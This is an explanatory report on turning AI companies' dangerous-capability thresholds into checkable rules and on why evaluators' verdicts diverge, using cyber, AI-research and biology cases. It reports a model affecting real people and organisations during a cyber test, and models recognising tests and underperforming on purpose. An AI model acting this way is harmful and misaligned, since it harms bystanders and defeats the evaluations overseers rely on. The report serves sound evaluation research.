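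Mowshowitz doubts that companies would apply even clear thresholds exactly as written. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way round it. If a model falls just short but is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch, he expects the company to act anyway. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they made the commitment in advance for exactly that situation. His prediction is partly reassuring about safety, but it is little help to a regulator, who can enforce only what a company wrote.

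The first public dispute of this kind came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability, so the two disagreed only about which safeguards its framework then required. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, whenever a model reaches High in cyber. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do.

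The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring safeguards whenever a model has High cyber capability. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and says that this second condition was not met. When the framework first appeared, the AI Lab Watch commentary listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High capability, but added the word "probably". OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by stating in the requirement itself whether the safeguards also depend on long-range autonomy, and which test result would show that a model has it.

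## Rewrite the threshold as a rule that can be checked

Marking up a threshold produces a list of words that evaluators could disagree about. The next step is to replace each word with an operational definition, which names a measurement and the result that settles the question. Two evaluators who apply the rule to the same test results should then reach the same verdict without guessing what the company meant.

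### What the rule must fix

A threshold can contain several numbers and still not be checkable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people know when a model is approaching one. One of the most specific company thresholds they collected comes from Magic, which develops AI for programming. It describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of compute and has a "substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". The table compares this wording with the eleven things a rule has to specify.

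| | What the rule must state | Magic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model does or helps someone do | Breaking critical infrastructure |
| Actor | Who uses the model, with what training and resources, or that the model works alone | A malicious person at the level of a talented undergraduate |
| Baseline | What to compare the result with, and its date | Not stated |
| Task set | The exact tasks and their version | Not stated |
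| Harness | The software, tools and instructions for running the model | Not stated |
| Compute budget | The most computation allowed per attempt | $1 million |
| Number of trials | How many attempts to make | Not stated |
| Pass mark | The score or rate that counts as crossing | "Substantial chance" |
| Uncertainty | Whether the estimate or one end of its error range must reach the pass mark | Not stated |
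| Time window | How long the actor has, or the period for measuring a rate | Three months |
| Inconclusive results | The verdict when the evidence supports neither answer | Not stated |

Magic is clearer than most companies about the actor, the budget and the time. But nobody can test a model by attacking a real power grid, so someone has to choose simulated tasks instead. Two evaluators who chose separately would probably choose different tasks.

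The threat should determine the choice of capability, as in the power-plant example from Gekker and colleagues. They look for a bottleneck for the attacker, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets the attacker operate on a much larger scale. Otherwise, a company may use a test just because it already has one.

Naming a benchmark doesn't fully specify the task set. Anterola and colleagues list two results for CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. On the full set of 1,507 tasks, the best success rate was about 20 percent. On a subset that OpenAI ran with its own harness, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. Part of the gap may exist because GPT-5.5 is a newer model. Still, if a rule required "at least 50 percent on CyberGym", evaluators could dispute which version to use.

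A pass mark also needs a rule for uncertainty. In the dispute over Anthropic's July models, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.97, just under the required factor of 2. Suppose the margin of error had been 0.2 either way. An evaluator who compares the estimate itself with the pass mark would answer "not crossed". One who requires the whole range to be on one side would answer "undecided", and one who uses the top of the range as a precaution would answer "crossed". The rule has to specify which comparison counts, because evaluators with the same estimate can otherwise reach different answers.

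When results are inconclusive, the rule should record whether the threshold was crossed separately from which safeguards were applied. OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as High as a precaution. One evaluator might record that as "crossed" and another as "undecided", even though they agree about the evidence and the safeguards. The clearest record would be "undecided, with the safeguards for a crossed threshold".

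### Cyber: one complete simulated attack

Anterola and colleagues tried to write minimum thresholds that every company could share, while leaving each company free to set stricter ones. Their cyber rule uses TLO, a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. A model crosses the threshold if its rate of completing the full attack is distinguishable from zero. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Evaluators must use a fixed harness and choose the number of runs in advance.

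The results at that budget were:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview cross the threshold, and the others do not. The rule tests the model working alone, so evaluators only have to count complete attacks. They don't have to choose a human actor or decide what "significant" help means. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview by the UK's AISI found 3 complete attacks in 10 runs instead of 6, but both results cross the threshold. If the pass mark had been half of all runs, the two verdicts would have differed. The choice of measure matters too, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview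 completed the same average number of steps.

Anterola and colleagues give two main reasons for drawing the line at zero. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success marks a real change. A line between no successes and one is also harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5 percent, which somebody would have to defend.

They recognise that a verdict could then depend on one lucky run. To prevent this, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, whose lower end, for a 95 percent interval, is the success rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For one success in ten runs, the lower end *p* is therefore given by

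1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.0025.

That is only a quarter of one percent, but it is above zero, so the model crosses the threshold. A model whose true success rate was exactly zero could never succeed, so a single success puts the lower bound above zero however many runs there are. Requiring a lower bound above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, and it gives no protection against a lucky run.

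The number of runs then strongly affects how strict the rule is. A model that completes the attack once in every hundred attempts on average has about a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs, but 63 percent in 100 runs. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number in advance but do not say what it should be, so one evaluator could choose 10 and another 100, and both would be following the rule. Even if they chose the same number, they could disagree by chance.

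A verdict of "not crossed" can rest on too few runs to rule out a substantial success rate. After no successes in 10 runs, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate extends to 31 percent, and after none in 15, it extends to 22 percent. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of the models with these results as below 5 percent, which the counts alone can't establish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average, which is some further evidence that it couldn't complete an attack. An evaluator counting only complete attacks would need 72 runs without a success to bring the top of the interval below 5 percent.

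A fuller version of the rule could set the pass mark at 5 percent and the number of runs at 72. The model crosses if the whole interval is above 5 percent and does not cross if the whole interval is below it. The verdicts would be:

- No complete attacks: not crossed.
- 1 to 8 complete attacks: undecided.
- 9 or more complete attacks: crossed.

This version would protect against a lucky run, but each evaluation could use up to 7.2 billion tokens, and someone would have to justify the 5 percent figure. A company that applied safeguards whenever the verdict was "undecided" would act after one success, just as it would under the original rule with 72 runs. The original rule is therefore reasonable as a precaution, as long as nobody takes "crossed" to mean that the model can complete the attack reliably.

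The rule also differs from OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability, the company threshold it resembles most. Anterola and colleagues observe that the first complete attacks came from models that OpenAI and AISI had independently identified as reaching a meaningful level. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and that model completed no attacks. This doesn't refute the proposal, because a shared minimum can be less strict than any company's own threshold. It does mean evaluators could agree perfectly under the new rule and still contradict OpenAI's determination.

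Anterola and colleagues also estimated that a publicly available model would add $67.9 billion in yearly harm if it were at the level of Mythos Preview, $55.9 billion if it were at the level of GPT-5.5, and $49.9 billion if it completed no attacks. Most of this harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, so the estimate doesn't rise sharply when a model completes its first attack. They calculated these figures from illustrative values of their own and say that their rule doesn't depend on them. Their evidence from TLO put the success rate of attacks on company networks at 60 percent, while multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage gave 8.4 percent. Evaluators would have to settle this sevenfold difference to agree on the harm, but they can count complete attacks without doing so.

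The proposal includes higher levels for finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended systems. Anterola and colleagues think AI has already reached the level for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software, because a system of AI agents found 203 previously unknown ones. They give no pass mark for that level, so another evaluator could accept the same count and still require more vulnerabilities.

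### AI research: five times the usual pace

Even a definition that names a measurement and a result can be impossible to apply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. A company reaches it when going without the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will lay off half of them as a test, so evaluators would have to estimate both losses. They could look at how much code the agents write, which tasks they can finish and how useful staff find them, but could weigh these signs differently. The paper offers its thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, and the definition serves that purpose well.

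Anterola and colleagues chose something that evaluators can calculate. Under their rule, a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation is:

```
rate = (new model's score - earlier model's score)
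       / time between their releases

crossed if
  rate / baseline rate >= 5
  and time between releases >= 3 months
```

Both models must come from the same company, and each must have scored higher than all the company's previous models. If the latest qualifying predecessor is less than three months older than the newer model, the evaluator uses an earlier one that is at least three months older.

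The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the faster pace to last "several months". Anterola and colleagues take this to mean three months, which lets them reconcile it with Anthropic's factor of two. If normal progress is one unit a year, the extra progress is

extra progress = (multiple of the normal pace − 1) × years.

Anthropic's threshold, a doubled pace for a year, adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of progress. OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold pace for "several months", also adds one if that means three months, since (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1. The two amounts are equal only if both companies mean the same normal pace. If "several months" meant six, OpenAI's threshold would require two extra years. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold threshold because it takes more advanced capabilities to trigger, so a company that accepts either threshold should be able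 to accept this one as a minimum.

They tested the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5 instead, which was 134 days older and scored 145. For the baseline, they used the 16-point rise over 357 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

rate = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

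baseline = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year

43.58 / 16.36 = 2.66

A comparison with Opus 4.6, which scored 152, gives a factor of 3.29. Under either comparison, Mythos Preview is well below the factor of five and does not cross the proposed threshold.

But 2.66 is above Anthropic's factor of two, so whether the model crossed the threshold depends on the other conditions. One is duration. Anthropic measures a doubling over a whole year, and the calculation covers only 134 days. Over that period the extra progress was (2.66 − 1) × 134/365, or about 0.6 of a year. An evaluator who waits for a full extra year would answer "not crossed", while one who expects the pace to continue could count the doubling now, because the policy also covers expected doublings.

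The policy's condition on cause also applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added the comparison with the fastest past progress three months after Mythos Preview, so an evaluator has to say which version of the policy the verdict is about.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. According to *Overview*, online notes on the card, the company was less confident of this than for any previous model. Its measure of acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the method. In a passage from the card that andsoitis posted on Hacker News, Anthropic traced the faster progress to "specific human research advances", which people had made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic could therefore accept that progress had more than doubled and still conclude that the model had not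 crossed the threshold. An outsider would need to know the history of those advances to check this explanation, and Anthropic wrote that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis of its determination legible.

Anterola and colleagues' wording requires the model to be "causing" the progress, but the formula they propose leaves out the cause. They argue that unusually fast progress deserves extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it makes other AI risks grow faster too. Evaluators then don't have to make the hard judgement of what caused the progress, but the formula measures how fast the company was improving its models before the new one could help. Mythos Preview could not have caused the gains that went into its own score, since it didn't exist yet.

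Other evaluators could make several choices differently:

| Choice | Multiple of the baseline pace |
|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues' calculation | 2.66 |
| Compare with Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 | 3.29 |
| Use a baseline of 13.6 points a year | 3.20 |
| Release the same model 61 days later | 1.83 |
| Misread every score by one point, in the least or most favourable direction | 2.07 to 3.43 |
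| Anthropic's own method | 1.86 to 4.3 |

The baseline of 13.6 points comes from a line that Anthropic fitted through eight of its models in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anterola and colleagues also recommend fitting a trend, either to 2018–2024 or to 2024 alone, but their own calculation uses only two models, the second from 2025. They point out that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold, and they would prefer to use the date when a model first became available inside the company, though outsiders often don't know that date.

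The range for misread scores matters because Anterola and colleagues took the scores from the PDF of the system card and warn that they are imprecise. An error of one point would not change the verdict under either factor. Anthropic's method gives a range because the result depends on which model marks the break between older and newer models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same online notes, the company fits one line to its older models and another to its newer ones, then divides the second slope by the first. Most of the benchmarks behind the scores are internal, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones.

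None of these choices produces a factor of five, but some produce a factor above two and others a factor below it. Evaluators would therefore agree about Mythos Preview under the proposed rule, but could easily disagree under a rule based only on whether progress had doubled. This agreement is partly luck, because the proposed threshold happens to be far above this model's factor. The same choices would lead evaluators to disagree about a model with a factor close to five.

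Forecasts also cause disagreement under Anthropic's threshold. In November, the company announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected, but Zinner notes that its filing did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A rule could still allow forecasts if it required the company to record a number, a date and a method. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with what happened, although only after the verdict.

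### AI research: a two-month time horizon

A proposal posted online in 2026 would replace OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research with a simpler rule that halts development when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed the limit. The proposal assumes that a good researcher needs about two months to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts. The choice of two months is somewhat arbitrary, according to the proposal, and having a concrete commitment in advance matters more.

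The time horizon measures what a model can do now, so evaluators applying this rule would not have to choose a baseline or decide what caused a change in the pace of progress. Delaying a release would not lower the result either. The rule could also give an earlier warning than the fivefold rule, since a model may be able to do months of research before it has had time to speed up progress.

It still leaves much of the checklist open, including the task set, the harness, the compute budget and whether the estimate or one end of its error range must pass two months. "Two months" is also ambiguous. It could mean two months of full-time work, which is about 340 hours, or two calendar months, which is about 1,460. The second figure is roughly four times the first, or about two doublings. The proposal assumes that time horizons double every three and a half months, so the halt would come about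 seven months later under the second reading.

There would also be little evidence for a verdict. Anterola and colleagues chose not to use METR's measure because, as of May 2026, the best models could already complete nearly all of its tasks. To measure a horizon of two months, METR or another body would need much longer tasks and good estimates of how long skilled people take to finish them. Otherwise evaluators would have to extrapolate from shorter tasks, and they could do so in different ways.

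### Biology: no usable rule yet

Anterola and colleagues could not write a rule for biology that an evaluator could apply today. They found that the companies' lower biology thresholds are fairly similar, since all concern help for people with limited expertise or resources. They think the main obstacle is a lack of evidence.

They looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as TLO does for cyber. The best models must not already be close to its maximum score, groups other than its developer must have validated it, and it must cover the whole process the threshold is about. They found no test that meets all three conditions. Models already do very well on some tests of knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent, so "better than experts" would no longer distinguish between leading models. The test also covers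 only part of what an attacker would need.

Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closest to measuring the danger. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that the company gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Other groups can't check the results by repeating the trials, because the method isn't standardised.

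An earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND compared teams that had a language model with teams that had only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The proposed rule would require evidence of how much a model helps with each part of the work, which this result does not provide because RAND scored whole plans.

Risk estimates are also harder to check for biological attacks than for cybercrime. Analysts can compare a model of cybercrime with records of real attacks and correct its errors. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record, so estimates of how likely one is to succeed, with or without AI, depend on expert judgement. If two panels of experts gave different estimates, no record of outcomes would show which was closer.

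Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future rule. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success (its uplift) and give a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of results. The model would cross the threshold if its uplift exceeded a level set in advance, such as a doubling, "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios". The rule would count only the model's help with the parts of the work that currently hold attackers back.

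Even in this outline, evaluators could read "90th percentile" in two ways. Suppose the model at least doubles the chance of success in 15 percent of the simulations. On a literal reading, the model crosses the threshold because the 90th percentile is at least a doubling. An evaluator who took the phrase to mean 90 percent confidence would want a doubling in nine simulations out of ten and would answer "not crossed". The first reading is much more cautious, and a finished rule would have to specify which one applies.

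The estimates do not exist yet. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is developing methods to produce them as part of the EU's preparations for applying its AI Act. Until it or another group succeeds, evaluators can agree on the tests they ran and the scores, but they have no shared rule for turning those scores into a verdict.

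## Give every evaluator the same access and test conditions

Two evaluators can apply the same checkable rule and still reach different verdicts if they saw different things. Even without a second evaluator, AISI's count of complete network attacks by Claude Mythos Preview rose from 3 in 10 runs to 6, probably because AISI tested two models under one name. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview, and that the paper's data come from the newer one, while AISI's first report used the older one.

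The newer version was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, so it was probably more capable. The counts alone don't establish this, because if the two versions had the same success rate, nine successes in twenty runs would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time. A reader who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" couldn't have told whether the results differed because the version was new or because the test was unreliable.

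### The parts of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators who want comparable verdicts need to match more than these three conditions.

| Part of access | What to write down | How a difference can change the verdict |
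|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, and whether the developer may change it during testing | A later version may be able to do more |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters are on | A refusal can look like inability |
| Tools | Which software the model may use, and whether it has internet access | A model may need to look something up to succeed |
| View inside the model | Outputs only, or also written reasoning and internal signals | Reasoning can show that a model refused or held back |
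| Company documents | Training data, internal test results, details of safeguards | An evaluator may learn that the answers were in the training data |
| Compute | Tokens per attempt, number of attempts, and any feedback | A model may run out of budget before it finishes |
| Time | Working days, and whether evaluators can repeat a faulty test | A broken test can look like a weak model |
| Freedom to publish | Who can edit or delay the findings, and what stays secret | The public verdict may differ from the private one |

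Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model and retrain it.

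Evaluators with different access can get different results from the same test. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a question with probability 0.3. An evaluator with grey-box access can read that number directly from the token probabilities. An evaluator with black-box access has to estimate it by asking repeatedly, and in ten tries will usually see between one and six correct answers.

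Evaluators' time with a model varies just as much, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both kinds of error, because evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities and can rerun tests that overstated one.

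The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these descriptions to three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. If they are right, a company could give one evaluator the lowest level and another the highest, and defend both as appropriate.

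Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and a version of a model without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, legal agreements and other safeguards can probably manage these risks. A company could easily equalise access by restricting every evaluator to the lowest level, but they would then agree more often partly because they would all miss the same things.

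*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims there. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. This arrangement could widen the gap in access between evaluators, because an embedded evaluator could see how staff use unreleased models, while an outsider with an API connection cannot. A second evaluator would need a similar position to check the first one's verdict.

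The terms of publication can hide disagreement between evaluators. Anthropic, for instance, had the chance to edit METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2. Even if a company changes nothing of substance, readers can't tell whether an evaluator began with a different verdict. Recording each verdict before the company sees it would solve this, even if some of the evidence had to stay confidential.

Access can also change from one round of tests to the next. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off Anthropic's safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the test.

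UK AISI had provided internet access because real attackers have it. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Most testing resumed around the start of October under tighter controls, which UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The change was sensible, but it makes scores harder to compare. A model that used to find a known exploit online might now fail the same task, so its score would fall even though the model hadn't changed.

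### What an equal compute budget means

Many evaluators give models a fairly small number of tokens, so a model may score low only because it ran out. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, with up to 12 models. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they ran six models through the same harness, with five attempts per task under each condition. They allowed 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, where 1 million is typical. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, they allowed 5 million instead of 64,000.

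Larger budgets substantially improved results on both of these benchmarks and on the cyber tests, but made less difference on some others. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small budget can therefore hide progress. Two evaluators who each allow 1 million tokens might agree that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, when they might have agreed that it is more dangerous had they each allowed 10 million.

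Evaluators can also divide the same token budget differently. One might use ten million tokens on a single long attempt, while another splits them across ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked best on benchmarks of separate questions and worst on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist, such as changes to files on a computer.

Results also depend on whether the model gets feedback. In one condition, the model learned whether each submission was correct and could try again, while in the other it received only an acknowledgement. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a benchmark of software problems. Whether evaluators should give feedback probably depends on the threat, since a hacker often knows at once whether an attack worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen has no correct answers to check their work against.

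McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how success changes with compute instead of giving a single score. A threshold rule still needs one token budget, but the trend shows how far to trust a verdict of "not crossed". If success is still rising when the tokens run out, the verdict holds only up to that budget, and a better-funded attacker could get more from the model.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

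Results also vary when nothing about the test changes. In measurement standards, repeatability is how closely results match when the same people measure the same thing several times over a short period, with the same procedure and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results match when the people, equipment or location differ.

Laboratories measure both through comparison exercises. An organiser might send several laboratories portions of the same water sample and ask each to measure the lead in it several times. The organiser then compares the spread of results within each laboratory with the differences between laboratories. In the standard calculation, which uses variances (squared standard deviations), the two parts add up:

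reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

Suppose that each evaluator's scores vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that evaluators' long-run averages differ with a standard deviation of 12. If each evaluator does one run, their scores will have a standard deviation of √(5² + 12²) = 13 points. If each averages 25 runs, the variation due to chance falls from 5 points to 1, but the total falls only to about 12, because more runs can't remove a difference in set-up.

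The EU Code's definition of a reproducible evaluation is closer to repeatability, because it assumes the same code and conditions. A company could meet it without learning what a second team would find using its own test harness.

AI test scores can vary widely when the same test is repeated. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 complete runs of one unchanged set-up on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with an average of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The model took different routes through the tasks each time. The AI system that graded it also wrote new criteria for each run, so it could grade the same task by different standards in different runs.

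If a threshold set the pass mark on this test at 70 percent, two evaluators who each ran it once would disagree about half the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With a pass mark of 60 percent, they would disagree only about 8 percent of the time. Averaging 23 runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.1 points, which is enough to settle most cases but not one as close as a score of 69.4 against a pass mark of 70.

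*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what happens when the evidence changes. It rates AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, on an eight-level scale of engineering quality. AI judges score 40 features, such as whether an agent stops within set limits and protects secrets, and fixed rules turn the scores into a level.

Naik and colleagues applied this to the code and documentation of 30 public agents. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels matched, but only 11 of 22 matched when the evidence changed. For 12 of the 30 agents, the first result was undecided because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed.

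AgentStripes grades how well engineers built a piece of software, not whether a model is dangerous, and nobody has yet validated its levels. Almost all of the judges' first results also fell into two categories, with 17 agents at one stripe, 12 undecided and only one at two stripes. Judges assigning results at random in those proportions would match about half the time, so the 27 matches are less impressive than they look, and the 11 may be little better than chance. Still, the comparison suggests that a fixed set of rules can give fairly stable verdicts when the evidence is fixed and unstable ones when it differs.

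### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have begun to run exercises that resemble laboratory comparisons. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) describes a joint exercise on AI agents in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The aim was to improve shared methods, not to decide whether any model had crossed a threshold.

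A later exercise by two of the members measured reproducibility more directly. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested three models on 12 office tasks. In one task, an agent had to send a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its own company was considering suing that company.

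The institutes shared the tasks, the marking criteria and the AI judge, but each built its own harness. They wrote the criteria as yes-or-no questions and kept them factual where possible. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed any API keys instead of any "sensitive information". Each institute ran every task ten times per model, which gave 60 runs for each half of the table. The figures are the share of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion.

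| Tasks | Model | Singapore's harness | Korea's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other, which is closer than the run-to-run variation on LiveMCPBench might suggest. The sixth pair differs by 23 points. With a pass mark of 50 percent on Singapore's tasks, Model B would have passed in Singapore but not in Korea. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time in any one comparison, but this is the largest of six, and the probability of finding at least one such gap rises with the number of comparisons. Nearly all of Model B's runs on these tasks were fully safe at both institutes, so the gap came from a difference in how often it completed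 the tasks correctly.

Evaluators' results can also differ when their totals are similar. On Korea's tasks, Model C met 89.7 percent of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs but 74.2 percent in Korea's, even though its share of perfect runs was almost the same. The ranking also changed, with Model B meeting the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and Model A meeting the most overall in Korea's.

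Baek and colleagues conclude that reproducing results is difficult with independently built harnesses. Singapore's and Korea's differed in several ways at once. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, which are not equivalent limits. Singapore used imitation or local versions of the software tools, while Korea used some live services. The simulated customer or colleague joined the conversation directly in Singapore's version, but in Korea's the agent had to use a tool to contact them. The exercise can't show which difference mattered most.

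A minor rule about unfinished runs measurably affected the results. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's tasks that hit its limit, while Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, its figures for Models A, B and C would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, all within 2 points of Korea's. The evaluators should therefore decide in advance how to treat unfinished runs.

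The exercise probably understates how much separate evaluators would differ, because it kept the judge and criteria the same. A shared harness would be better for testing whether a threshold's wording is clear, since it removes one source of disagreement, but separate harnesses are better for testing whether another evaluator would reach the same verdict.

### When organisations score the same model

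Except in planned exercises, outsiders rarely have scores from two organisations to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5 percent. These groups are a small and possibly unusual set, and the 5 percent cutoff doesn't account for chance.

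It is usually impossible to find out why scores differ. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every agent benchmark result lacked the evaluation's plan and limits. Where both the developer and an outside group had reported a score, the developers' entries contained an average of 0 percent of the basic settings, and the outside groups' entries contained 16.6 percent.

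Two scores with the same name sometimes measure different things. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports ranges of 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The popular software packages for running these tests don't all score the same thing; one, for instance, compares the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of answers. *SafetyRepro* also found that, on every benchmark it examined, the choice of configuration could change which of two models looked safer.

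Even the software that serves the model can affect test results. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) explains that these programs may format a conversation, divide text into tokens or choose the next token differently, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Another evaluator therefore needs to know more than the model and the benchmark to reproduce a score.

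The same problem affects the baselines that many thresholds rely on. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reported scores from rerunning the rival models under the same set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. If an evaluator copies an old model's score from a test with a 1-million-token budget and gives the new model 10 million tokens, part of the apparent improvement comes from the larger budget. The evaluator should rerun the old model too, if it is still available.

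### Models that recognise tests

A water sample contains the same amount of lead in every laboratory, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of dangerous tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and 30 percent when it does. One evaluator builds a realistic environment, and the model suspects a test in 20 percent of tasks. Another builds a cruder one, and it suspects a test in 80 percent. Their expected scores are:

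0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 percent

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 percent

If two evaluators tested the same model with the same tasks and budget, but only one used a crude test environment, they would probably reach opposite verdicts at a pass mark of 50 percent. If both used the crude environment, they would probably agree, wrongly, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

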